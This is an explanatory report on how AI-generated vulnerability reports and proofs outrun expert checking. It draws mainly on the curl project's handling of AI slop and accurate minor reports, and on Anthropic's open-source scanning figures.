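# When AI Produces Claimed Results Faster Than Experts Can Verify Them

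## What it takes to check a claim, and how checking falls behind

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce claimed results in large numbers: reports of software faults, mathematical proofs, recipes for new materials, and molecules that might become drugs. Before other people can rely on such a result, someone who had no part in producing it has to check it. An AI system can often produce another claimed result in minutes, but checking one takes experts hours, and sometimes years. These experts take a long time to train, and their number does not grow in step with AI output.

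In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a team led from Google DeepMind gave an AI system 700 open mathematics problems. The team could not have checked all the answers by hand, so it used an AI verifier to discard most of them before any mathematician looked.

### From a claim to a repair

Work on a candidate result has four stages, and different people may bear the burden of each. First, a person or program produces the candidate. Triage then sorts incoming candidates by urgency and likely validity, either before a full check or in place of one. In the checking stage, a named checker applies a standard to determine whether the claim holds. Finally, someone acts on the result by fixing the software, publishing the theorem or treating a patient.

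Checking a reported security flaw in software can take longer than fixing it. Open-source projects depend on maintainers, often volunteers, who look after the code and decide what changes in it. Daniel Stenberg founded and still leads curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on phones, cars and televisions. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) lists what he does with a security report: he verifies the claim, judges its importance, writes a patch, works out when the fault entered the code, writes a public advisory, and corresponds with the reporter and his own team throughout. Only the first two tasks are checking, but they can take most of the time. According to the slides of a later talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), assessing an issue takes hours to days, while the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the fault.

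A fault can remain unrepaired after it is confirmed. *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, an article by the security consultancy SRLabs, explains that after a fault is found, maintainers have to accept the report, merge a fix and ship a release, and users then have to install it. A count of reported faults does not show how many have gone through any of these steps.

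### What can be wrong with a claim

The simplest failure is a false claim. In *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners*, Contrast Security, a company that sells security products, describes having an AI model scan a large business application. The model flagged a database query as critically open to attack. The query did insert text in a risky way, but the text was a constant written into the program, which no outsider could alter. An engineer had to trace the code to find that out.

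Other claims are true but trivial. A bug is any fault in software, but it is a vulnerability only if an attacker could use it to do harm. A report can therefore describe a bug correctly and still be wrong to call it a security problem. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page states that most reports to the kernel's security team concern ordinary bugs. Similarly, a mathematical proof can be correct but answer a question that any specialist could have settled in an afternoon if asked.

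A correct result may duplicate an earlier one, and experts can spend time on it before anyone recognises this. Kernel developers have found that when one researcher uncovers a bug with AI, others tend to report the same bug, often on the same day. In mathematics, the original result may be decades old, and finding it means searching a literature that uses different words for the same thing.

Checking is most awkward when a claim is true but doesn't address the intended question. Some of the problems that Feng and colleagues attempted contained wording errors or technical terms with more than one accepted meaning. In those cases, the system correctly solved the problem as written but not the one intended. Their mathematicians spent more time checking whether the system had solved the intended problem and searching for earlier solutions than checking whether the arguments were correct.

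The share of valid candidates therefore means little unless the reader knows which of these faults the checker counted. Given the same pile of reports, a person who checks only whether there is a bug will report a much higher share than one who checks whether it is a new vulnerability that matters.

### How a backlog grows

Suppose that *a* candidates arrive each day and experts check *c* of them. The backlog, meaning the candidates received but not yet checked, grows by *a* − *c* each day. In an invented example, five people each spend eight hours a day on two-hour checks, so *c* is 20. If 30 candidates arrive each day, the backlog grows by 10 a day and reaches 1,000 after 100 days. A candidate that arrives then will wait 50 days if candidates are checked in order of arrival. Even if no more arrived, the five people would need 50 days to clear the backlog.

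The rate *c* also depends on the candidates. Invented reports can be quick to dismiss, but Stenberg notes in his slides that higher-quality reports take more time. If better candidates increased the average check from two hours to four, *c* would fall to 10 and the backlog would grow twice as fast, even if the number arriving stayed the same.

The economics paper *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) instead examines what fraction of candidates are checked at all. In its example, machines can handle a fifth of the checking at any volume, and people have time for half of the rest, so the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. When the volume doubles and the staff stays the same, people can cover only a quarter of their part, and the share drops to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. If machines could do all the checking, the share would stay at one whatever the volume. The quantity to compare across fields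 is therefore how much of a check a machine can do.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has had a backlog of this kind since early 2024. Its database adds severity scores and lists of affected products to the entries in CVE, the public international catalogue of software vulnerabilities. NIST (2026) reported in April that submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its staff processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. NIST now processes only entries that meet certain risk criteria, which it acknowledges may miss some serious ones, and has moved most of the old backlog to a category named "Not Scheduled". Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, as telling a conference that "our ability to keep up is just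 not there". NIST does not blame AI for the backlog, so this example is better evidence that submissions can outpace checking than it is of AI's effect.

People may use unchecked candidates instead of holding them in a queue for verification. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues from a theoretical model that as the cost of automated work falls faster than the cost of human verification, firms will come under pressure to use the output unverified, which would let risks build up unseen. A count of the backlog would miss this predicted outcome because it leaves out work that people use without checking.

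### What each valid claim costs

The time an expert needs, on average, to find one valid claim is the time per check divided by the share of candidates that are valid. If a check takes two hours and 15% of candidates are valid, the expert must check between six and seven candidates, which takes about 13 hours. If only 5% are valid, the expert must check 20, which takes 40 hours, 38 of them spent on claims that fail. Stenberg put curl's valid share for 2025 even lower, at under 5%.

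Two hours is a mid-range estimate for checking a security report. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*, a software company's account of its own triage system, gives 30 to 60 minutes of a senior engineer's time for a typical report. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, gave a range of two to eight hours in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*. The estimates differ partly because people draw the line between a first look and a full assessment in different places.

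The rule also assumes that a bad claim takes as long to check as a good one. If an expert could dismiss each invalid candidate in half an hour and still spent two hours on each valid one, the expert time per valid result at a 5% share would fall from 40 hours to 11.5. That time therefore depends heavily on how quickly experts can recognize false claims, and AI has made false claims more polished.

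Stenberg's October slides quote an example of how much more it can cost to review findings than to produce them. It comes from Contrast Security, which has a commercial interest in the weaknesses of AI scanners. The company used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to run a simple scan of a 1.8-million-line application. The scan took seven hours, cost $315 in model fees, and returned 3,560 findings, 1,000 of them rated high in severity. Contrast estimated that reviewing them all would cost about $128,000, allowing 30 minutes of an engineer's time per finding at $72 an hour. That works out to $36 to review each finding, compared with roughly nine cents to produce it.

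The $128,000 was calculated by multiplication rather than actually spent, and Contrast notes that the figure assumes every finding deserves a review, when many do not. The company describes the vast majority of the findings as noise. If one in 20 held up, each valid finding would cost $720 in review. At 15%, it would cost $240. Contrast also tried a more careful method, using specialised AI agents that each looked for one class of vulnerability. The findings were better, but from a partial run the company estimated that the whole application would cost $43,000 to $107,000 in fees, or $65,000 to $150,000 including review. Much of the expense had moved from checking findings to producing them, and the total remained in the same range.

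### What a fast filter saves and what it loses

One remedy is to screen candidates with a quick filter, human or automatic, before the slow check. Every filter passes some invalid candidates, which wastes checking time, and rejects some valid ones, which nobody may ever look at again. A stricter filter wastes less checking time but rejects more valid candidates.

In a hypothetical example, 50 of 1,000 candidate results are valid, and each result takes two hours to check. A lenient filter rejects 80% of the invalid candidates and 10% of the valid ones. A harsh filter rejects 96% of the invalid candidates and 40% of the valid ones.

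| | No filter | Lenient filter | Harsh filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid candidates passed on | 50 | 45 | 30 |
| Invalid candidates passed on | 950 | 190 | 38 |
| Hours to check everything passed on | 2,000 | 470 | 136 |
| Hours per valid claim found | 40 | 10.4 | 4.5 |
| Valid claims rejected | 0 | 5 | 20 |

The best filter depends on how many hours experts have. With 470 hours, experts who pick unfiltered candidates at random will check 235 and find about 12 valid claims. In the same time, they will find 45 with the lenient filter and 30 with the harsh one. With only 136 hours, the harsh filter is best. Experts still find 30 valid claims with it, compared with about 13 with the lenient filter and about three with no filter. Skipping the filter avoids rejecting valid claims, but this doesn't help if experts never get to most of them.

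Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, put the trade in a formula. Let *p* be the valid share, *r* the share of invalid candidates that the filter rejects, and *w* the share of valid candidates that it wrongly rejects. Then

reviews per valid claim = 1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *w*))

For the lenient filter, this gives 5.2 reviews, or 10.4 hours. The researchers advise first setting a low ceiling for *w* and then making *r* as high as possible. The ceiling comes first because valid claims are rare and losing one may mean losing a discovery.

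The researchers tested the idea on mathematical solutions already known to be correct or incorrect, with the reference answers hidden from the models. For one filter, they asked a fairly weak model, gpt-oss-120b, 16 times whether a solution was sound and counted the votes. When allowed to lose 5% of the valid solutions to university competition problems, this filter rejected 38.4% of the invalid ones. In the researchers' own method, the model searches a solution piece by piece for possible errors and then judges each alleged error separately. This method rejected 70.4% under the same conditions. Neither filter could reject anything when no valid solutions could be lost. After extra training in judging alleged errors, the researchers' method could reject 85.8% of the invalid solutions to the competition problems and 57.8% of those to research-level problems without losing any valid ones. The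 researchers chose each filter's cut-off using the same solutions on which they scored it, so the filters would probably do somewhat worse on new solutions.

Elastic already uses its system on real reports, at about $2 each, and a person makes every final decision. In a test on 764 old reports, the system matched the human verdict 85% of the time. Agreement is a weak measure when most reports are bad, because if only 5% were valid, a filter that rejected everything would agree with the experts 95% of the time. A more telling measure is the share of the system's favoured reports that human analysts had accepted, which was only 68% in a smaller sample that Elastic used for tuning. Contrast Security had three AI models vote on its scanner's findings, and its engineers found that half of the remaining findings were still false.

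### Three kinds of check

To check a reported software fault, the checker tries to trigger it again, ideally with a reproducer, a small program or input that triggers the fault on demand. The Linux kernel's developers require a reproducer with every security report, along with a way to confirm that the fault has occurred, and they don't consider a problem a security bug if nobody can reproduce it. SRLabs advises companies not to start work on a finding until it comes with a reproducer, a failing test or an argument that an attacker could reach the flaw, which shifts part of the work back to the producer. Elastic's system runs the steps from a report on an isolated machine. Each attempt costs between $0.80 and $4.90, and about half the attempts confirm the finding. A working reproducer proves that the fault exists, but someone still has to judge whether it gives an attacker anything new.

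Mathematicians check a proof by reading it. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) breaks this kind of reading into steps for scientific claims in general. The reader has to identify the central claims, find the support for each, recover unstated assumptions, and test whether the support holds. An author structures the argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. A formal proof avoids much of that repetition because its author writes it in a language, such as Lean, that lets a computer check every step. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a trial of five AI systems on 68 open problems, at $300 a problem, that accepted only formally verified solutions. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other systems solved none. Even with a formal proof, people have to check that the theorem written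 in the formal language is the one they meant. Feng and colleagues add that formal verification cannot show whether a result is already in the literature. It also does not guarantee that anyone understands the proof, which Goldberg (2026), in *Mathematics and AI*, treats as a separate question from whether the theorem is true.

To test a predicted material or drug, researchers have to make it and measure its properties. For a drug, they also have to give it to patients and follow what happens to them. Researchers often report a hit rate, the share of tested candidates that show the desired property in a laboratory. A single good measurement can come from an impure sample or from chance, so scientists value replication, which means independently repeating an experiment or analysis to see whether the result holds. Replication can be fast when the experiment runs entirely on a computer. In *What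 We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Abid describes a 19-day event in the summer of 2026 at which 1,221 people used AI coding agents to re-examine 2,226 papers from a machine-learning conference. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. Independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers, so somebody would have to check those replications too. Clinical trials can't be sped up in a comparable way, because a trial that measures survival after five years takes at least five years, however quickly a program proposed the drug.

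## curl: from invented bug reports to real but minor ones

The curl project publishes the security reports it has dealt with, including the wrong ones, so outsiders can see how AI has changed its workload. In 2025 the main nuisance was AI slop, meaning plausible AI output with little or no valid content, submitted without checking. By the autumn of 2026 the slop had almost gone, and the maintainers were struggling with accurate reports of minor faults, sometimes ten a day.

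### How the team assesses a report

In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), Stenberg describes how curl handled vulnerability reports in September 2025. A report arrived privately through HackerOne, a commercial platform for reporting vulnerabilities, and someone on curl's security team usually replied within an hour. Over the next hours or days, several members ran any code the reporter had supplied, asked questions and discussed whether the behaviour was a security problem. They quickly closed most reports and moved ordinary bugs to the public bug tracker.

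When the team accepted a report, it worked out with the reporter what triggered the flaw and what harm it could cause, and rated its severity LOW, MEDIUM, HIGH or CRITICAL. It also prepared the patch and the advisory and assigned a CVE number, which curl has the authority to do for its own flaws. About a week before the next release, it warned the people who package curl for open-source operating systems. curl's *CVE-2026-18924* (2026) describes a routine case in which a researcher at SRLabs reported a LOW flaw on 5 August 2026 and curl shipped the fix on 2 September.

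The team had seven members in 2025 and now has six, all experienced maintainers who are unpaid for the role. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that each report took three or four members between 30 minutes and three hours apiece, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. Eight reports had arrived in the week before he wrote, which meant 12 to 96 person-hours of work. Some of his colleagues had perhaps three hours a week for curl.

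### Anatomy of an invented report

In May 2025 a HackerOne user reported a "novel exploit" in curl's handling of HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol that carries web pages. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) recounts how Stenberg presented the report at FOSDEM, an open-source conference. The report looked complete, with a program to demonstrate the attack, a description of the test set-up, and output from GDB, a tool for pausing and inspecting a running program. But the function it named did not exist in curl, and the GDB session was fake. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on it.

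A text search shows within seconds that a function is missing from curl's code, but a reporter can misname the function and still describe a real fault. The function might also have belonged to one of the outside libraries that do much of curl's HTTP/3 work. In mid-2025, users could choose among four combinations of these libraries. The debugger output looked like proof that the program had crashed on somebody's machine. A checker who follows the same steps without a crash has to consider whether a different library or setting explains the difference. To rule the flaw out, someone has to know the code well enough to say that the described situation cannot arise.

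Many such reports were recognizable by their writing style. Stenberg told the audience that they were too polite, in perfect English and full of bullet points, and that reporters answered questions with a chatbot's apologies. These traits are signs that an AI wrote the text, but they don't show whether the claim is true. In 2026 curl received many valid reports with the same traits.

About 20% of curl's submissions in the first half of 2025 were recognisable slop and about 5% were genuine vulnerabilities, so most were neither. Deleting all the recognisable slop unread would have raised the valid share only from 5% to about 6%. Stenberg suspected that AI lay behind many of the other bad reports too, but he couldn't tell at a glance. At FOSDEM he estimated that one report in six used to describe a real security flaw, but that only one in 20 or 30 now did.

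### Forms, bans and the end of the bounty

curl first tried to make reporters take responsibility for what they sent. Willison (2025) reproduces Stenberg's announcement from May 2025 that every reporter would have to state whether they had used AI. Those who said yes could expect further questions to test whether they understood their own report. The team would also immediately ban anyone who submitted slop. At that point, Stenberg wrote, curl had not received a single valid security report made with AI help.

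Neither measure worked for long. After three or four reports, people stopped admitting that they had used AI, and a banned user could open a new account the next day. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation when a project rejects a report, but this hardly deters someone with a new account. Stenberg also mocked some offenders in public, which helped a little.

The remaining option was to change the financial incentives. curl had run a bug bounty since 2019, paying $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. By July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities, and Stenberg had considered it a success. He thought about charging reporters a fee, refundable if the report was good, but this seemed hostile for an open project, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect it. Dropping the reward was easier, though he expected to lose some skilled researchers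 and doubted that it would stop people who sincerely believed they were helping.

A burst of reports in January 2026 led curl to end its bug bounty programme on 31 January. According to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* (2026), curl received seven reports within sixteen hours, and had 20 for the year so far. Some of the seven described real bugs, and the team spent "a good while" on them before concluding that none was a vulnerability. Stenberg announced the end of the programme in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). In its new policy, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said the bounty gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems.

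At the same time, the project moved its security reports from HackerOne to GitHub, the site that hosts its code. It returned to HackerOne on 1 March but did not bring back the bounty. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg calls the move to GitHub a mistake and lists its problems. GitHub emailed the full text of each confidential report, and email is not reliably secure. The team also could not publish rejected reports there, label them as slop to keep statistics, or discuss a report without the reporter seeing.

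### More reports, and most of them accurate

Fewer reports came in during February, and Stenberg wondered whether the slop would return when curl went back to HackerOne. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), written in April, he reports that slop was no longer a problem. Submissions had changed in character from the day curl returned, and they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. According to daily.dev's summary of the post, also titled *High-Quality Chaos*, the share of reports that the team confirmed as vulnerabilities was back to about 15–16%. Twice as many reports with three times the valid share means roughly six times as many vulnerabilities to fix and announce.

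Ending the bounty might explain part of the improvement, since it removed the reason to send guesses, but Stenberg credits better AI tools. When a reader asked what curl had done differently, he replied, under his user name bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". According to the daily.dev summary, maintainers of dozens of other projects reported the same trend in a poll, which gives his explanation some support because they had not all just closed a bounty. A social media poll is weak evidence, but curl's own figures cannot separate the effect of better tools from the effect of ending the bounty.

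| Period | Reports reaching curl | Share confirmed by curl's team |
|---|---|---|
| Before the slop | fewer than two a week in 2024 | about 1 in 6 |
| First half of 2025 | about two a week | about 5% |
| Spring 2026 | about one a day | about 15–16% |
| Late October 2026 | about ten a day for some days | thirteen vulnerabilities awaiting release |

In an ordinary week in April 2026, the curl team received seven new reports, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 11 April. The team confirmed one, and most of the others were what it calls "just bugs", or cases in which the documentation was unclear. Even the team can find it hard to tell a bug from a vulnerability. Stenberg wrote in his email of 18 April that he had confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the coming release, then withdrawn the verdict because the fault was just a bug.

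The number of vulnerabilities awaiting publication kept setting records. In his email of 5 June 2026, he mentioned thirteen, more than curl had published with any earlier release. In October, *curl 8.23.0* announced 24 fixes at once. curl had fixed 167 vulnerabilities in its history up to July 2025, and it fixed another 72 in the next fifteen months.

More searchers also meant more duplicates. In *Do excellent vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg warns reporters that the team may have already seen their finding seven times. He asks for a first paragraph in the reporter's own words, because someone who can't explain a flaw in a few sentences does not yet understand it. He also asks for a patch and a reproducer, which the maintainers need to test the fix and must write themselves if the reporter leaves it out. AI has made this part of the job much easier for reporters, but it has also made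 the reports hundreds of lines long, often with the same explanation repeated several times.

### A month without reports

By June the team was worn out, and Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that curl would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July until 3 August, except from customers with paid support contracts. The maintainers spent the month on holidays, neglected features and documentation. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg calls the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while.

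The team had feared that many reports would arrive at once when it reopened. The first came within 30 minutes, but Stenberg counted only seven in the first week in his email of 8 August 2026. The team confirmed one of them as a LOW-severity vulnerability. At the earlier rate of more than one a day, over 30 reports would have come in during the pause, so most people evidently had not saved them up. They may have sent their findings elsewhere, lost interest or not looked at all. Stenberg could not yet say whether attackers had gained anything from the pause, but he said he would be surprised if they had.

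The relief did not last. In his email of 24 October 2026, he describes receiving about ten new reports a day over a weekend and the several days that followed, and spending most of a week sorting, answering, fixing and dismissing them.

### Sharing the work and raising the bar

Two days later, curl began handling minor vulnerabilities in public. Reporters now file anything they believe to be LOW or MEDIUM as an ordinary GitHub issue and use HackerOne only for HIGH and CRITICAL flaws. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg says the team can quickly place over 90% of submissions below HIGH. He doesn't expect a public report to take less work, but he hopes that more people will share it and that outsiders will find mistakes in a fix before release. Whenever curl announces new CVEs, researchers already feed the released fixes to AI models to find similar faults that the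 team has missed.

The risk is that attackers also read the issues, which gives them a little longer to exploit a flaw before users get the fix. curl had already been putting its fixes for LOW and MEDIUM flaws into the public code before release, without mentioning security. A determined attacker could have found the flaws that way, but public reports make them easier to find. Some people worried that a reporter might mistake a serious flaw for a minor one and post it publicly. Stenberg answers that reporters practically never understate a problem.

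Stenberg (2026) describes the new procedure in *Scrutinize our assessments*. A maintainer tags each claimed vulnerability ASSESS, and anyone may comment. The team then replaces the tag with NONE, LOW or MEDIUM, and reconsiders if someone objects convincingly. The team still withholds the CVE database entry until the release that contains the fix.

That same week in October, the project limited each contributor to two open pull requests, which are proposed changes to its code. The number of AI-assisted proposals had risen steeply within about a month, and some contributors pasted in long generated explanations of changes that Stenberg suspected they did not understand. The limit applies whether or not a contributor uses AI, and is meant to have people get one change right before they send the next.

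The team is also making it harder for a fault to qualify as a LOW-severity vulnerability. Stenberg complains that AI models try strange combinations of curl's many options until something unexpected happens, though no real application would use curl that way. Other faults would show up every time, so a programmer would notice them immediately. He wants to refuse CVEs for faults that don't hurt actual users or applications.

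A CVE for such a fault makes work for many people outside the project. curl's *CVE-2026-10536* (2026) describes a memory error that occurs only if an application sets up dependencies between HTTP/2 transfers, resets curl's record of the transfer and then closes it. According to the advisory, this requires an "extremely rarely used" option for a feature generally considered deprecated. Yet INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10536* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability listings of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a score of 9.8 out of 10 and the label CRITICAL. The curl team doesn't assign numerical scores because it doesn't trust them, but others add them. Companies then run scanners that flag every affected copy. In August 2026, staff at a large US power company asked Stenberg to update a copy of libcurl, curl's program library, that their scanner had flagged in a Windows system folder. He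 couldn't, because another application had installed it and only that application's makers could safely replace it.

### Forty-five findings in one email

At the end of October, curl maintainer Max Dymond enrolled the project in OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for scanning open-source code for vulnerabilities. An automated email on 5 November gave the first results, which were 45 vulnerabilities, one MEDIUM and 44 LOW. It also listed 23 ordinary bugs, which the team set aside for later. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that each finding had its own report and reproducer, and many had a proposed patch. He filed the findings on GitHub one by one over several days to avoid overwhelming his colleagues.

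| Verdict of curl's maintainers | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, severity LOW | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Backwards: the existing code was right | 1 | 2% |

The five confirmed vulnerabilities include the one that Anthropic's analysis had rated MEDIUM. Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) described a real problem, a share that would have seemed absurdly high in early 2025. But the email presented all 45 as vulnerabilities, and only five (11%) were. This is why Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but "way too eager" to call a fault a vulnerability. Just bugs made up 80% of the findings, compared with an average of about 43% of the vulnerability reports to curl earlier in 2026. Part of the gap comes from curl's new, stricter bar for rating a vulnerability LOW, so the 11% is not directly comparable with the 15–16% in the spring.

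The backwards finding is the most instructive error. The scanner reported curl's correct way of doing something as a flaw and recommended an alternative. If the maintainers had made that change, they would have introduced the vulnerability the report warned about. A reproducer doesn't prevent this kind of mistake, because it shows only what the program does. Someone who knows what the program is supposed to do has to decide which behaviour is wrong.

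Stenberg doesn't say how many hours the batch took in total. At 1.5 person-hours each, the low end of his 2025 estimate, assessing the 45 findings would have taken about 68 hours, or 13.5 for each confirmed vulnerability. Fixing the bugs took additional time. A few of the proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Two weeks after the email, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed.

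The project also received reports of 36 ordinary bugs from it, and Stenberg says that curl joined willingly because such reports improve the code. But most of the problems were theoretical, and no user had ever run into them. He writes that the project may reconsider taking part if future batches are as trivial.

curl's experience with Aisle, a security firm that also searches code with AI, has been much happier. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, credits the firm with 35 published CVEs over a year or so, more than any other group or person has ever found in curl. He reports "nothing but positive experiences". Aisle, by its own count, supplied 18 of the 24 vulnerabilities that curl fixed in its October release. Skilled people at the firm stand behind the findings, and its employees have written several dozen changes to curl's code themselves. With Aisle, then, a good part of the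 checking and repair happens at the producer's expense. Stenberg doesn't give the number of Aisle's candidates that failed, so its hit-or-miss record cannot be set beside the 11%. The CVE with the 9.8 score was also AISLE's discovery, which shows that careful producers find remote flaws too.

### Why curl does not ignore the reports

Many opponents of AI tell Stenberg to ignore the slop. He replies in *"ignore the slop"* (2026) that the word no longer fits, because the hundreds of reports curl had received in the preceding months were typically accurate, though all of them involved AI to some extent. A flaw endangers users no matter who or what found it. Some of the maintainers also sell support for curl, and their contracts require them to provide secure releases.

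The team has also discussed a milder option, ignoring only the LOW vulnerabilities, but the rules of the CVE programme would keep this from working. If curl refuses to assign a number to a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and another organisation will assign one, so ignoring the report wouldn't keep the flaw out of the public catalogue. curl can refuse a number on the grounds that a fault isn't a vulnerability, and the higher bar for LOW relies on this.

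Stenberg's best evidence against ignoring AI reports is a flaw reported to curl on 15 September 2026. Luna Tong of Anthropic had found it with OSS Scanner six weeks before curl enrolled. It was a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. When curl uploaded data over HTTP/2, a malicious server could pause the upload, send part of a reply and cancel the transfer while keeping the connection open. curl then kept a pointer to memory that it later released. During the final clean-up, data from the server could land in that memory, and curl could run code chosen by the attacker.

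An attack needed an upload of about the right size and detailed knowledge of the victim's system, and the most likely result was a crash, so the team rated the flaw HIGH instead of CRITICAL. Still, Stenberg (2026) notes in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that curl had published only two other HIGH flaws since 2021. The maintainers confirmed the flaw within hours and moved the next release forward by two weeks.

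One such find means that someone has to read each report far enough to judge how serious it is. It does not make the many trivial reports worth a full investigation, and Stenberg doesn't argue that it does. The July pause suspended even this first reading for everyone without a support contract. If Tong's report had arrived on 1 July, it would have waited until 3 August.

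## Anthropic's scan of open-source software: 37,966 candidates and 629 patches

Anthropic, Luna Tong's employer, has sent thousands of vulnerability reports to other open-source projects. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partner organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The partners searched their own software, while Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic (2026) reports that by 2 November its models had flagged 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source code and maintainers had patched 629.

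### Two routes to the maintainer

Anthropic counts every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produces as a candidate, before any triage. It passes some of these to six outside security firms, giving priority to candidates of high or critical severity. A firm reproduces the fault, decides whether it is real and rates its severity. According to Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the checkers then look for an existing fix and send the maintainer a detailed report. A report counts as acknowledged once the maintainer responds, and a flaw counts as patched once the maintainer releases a fix, even if few users have installed it.

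Anthropic also sends some findings directly to maintainers without an outside check, for example when a maintainer asks for everything the model has found. It warns that these reports may contain false positives. By November, maintainers had received 5,087 reports, of which 3,225 had come directly from Anthropic and 1,862 had passed through the firms.

Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the counts for 22 May, when Anthropic opened its public dashboard. The November update came 164 days later.

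| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Average increase per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reviewed by the outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 27 |
| Confirmed by the firms | 1,726 | 6,009 | 26 |
| Reported to maintainers, by either route | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Acknowledged | 1,451 | 3,635 | 13 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 3 |

The number of candidates that no firm had reviewed grew by about 64 a day, from 21,119 to 31,590. Excluding those that went directly to maintainers, about 28,000 remain. At 27 a day, the firms would need almost three years to review them, even if Claude found nothing more. In June, Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the vulnerability data company VulnCheck, estimated in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026) that the backlog would take about 2.4 years at the pace of the first 60 days.

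Candidates arrived faster from September onward than the averages suggest. Anthropic's total was 26,153 early that month, so candidates had arrived at only about 30 a day over the summer, but the rate then rose to roughly 200 a day. The firms do not seem to have sped up their reviews to match. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) put the number reviewed at about 6,000 on 8 October, so fewer than 400 were reviewed in the next three and a half weeks, or about 15 a day.

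Work also piles up after the firms' review. They had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but fewer than a third had gone to a maintainer. Some will never go to one, because the bug was already known or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. Anthropic says many others are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

### A ledger of findings that nobody can read yet

Publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers, so outsiders can't examine most of what Anthropic counts. The company keeps a public ledger so that its claims can be checked later. The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November. Each entry begins as a hash, a string of characters that a program computes from a document. The same document always gives the same hash, and even a slight change gives a different one. In practice, nobody can reconstruct the document from the hash.

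Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes how Anthropic records and discloses each finding. Anthropic first writes a document with a fixed layout that gives the project, the place in the code, a description of the fault, its severity ratings, the steps to reproduce it and a separate hash of the program that demonstrates it. It then publishes only the document's SHA-3-512 hash and a date. After sending the report to the maintainer, it also publishes the severity ratings and the date of discovery. When the disclosure window (the time the maintainer has before the details become public) closes, Anthropic names the project and releases the document. Anyone can then recompute the hash and check it against the published one.

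A match proves that Anthropic had written exactly that text by the time the hash appeared in public. The company therefore can't quietly improve a finding afterwards, or copy a flaw someone else published in the meantime and claim to have had it first. A match does not prove that the flaw is real or that the "date committed" beside the hash is correct. Anthropic takes that date from its own records and says it can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. The difference could be months, since Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted only two bulk updates to the ledger between May and early September.

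### What the 94.2% means

The firms confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 candidates they reviewed, a true positive rate of 94.2%, up from 90.8% in May. Both rates include duplicates of bugs already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, perhaps because an attacker could hardly reach the code or because the project doesn't try to defend against that kind of attack. Anthropic says it counts these because it learns the maintainer's opinion only after sending the report. It adds that a firm may have wrongly confirmed or rejected a finding, and it considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one.

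*Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a smaller test of an early version of an Anthropic scanning service. Penetration testers, who are paid to break into systems to expose their weaknesses, reviewed 97 of its high- and critical-severity findings. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicates, and one was invalid. Under the dashboard's definition, 96 of the 97 (99%) were true positives, but only 85 (88%) would have been new to a maintainer.

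Maintainers apply an even stricter standard. Todd Ouska of wolfSSL, a cryptography library, said that 72 of the 74 reports it received were valid (97%) and five became CVEs (7%), as quoted by Cornelißen (2026) in *OSS Scanner*. Stenberg reported that curl's maintainers accepted five of 45 findings as vulnerabilities. Garrity recalls that of five earlier Mythos findings in curl, three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability.

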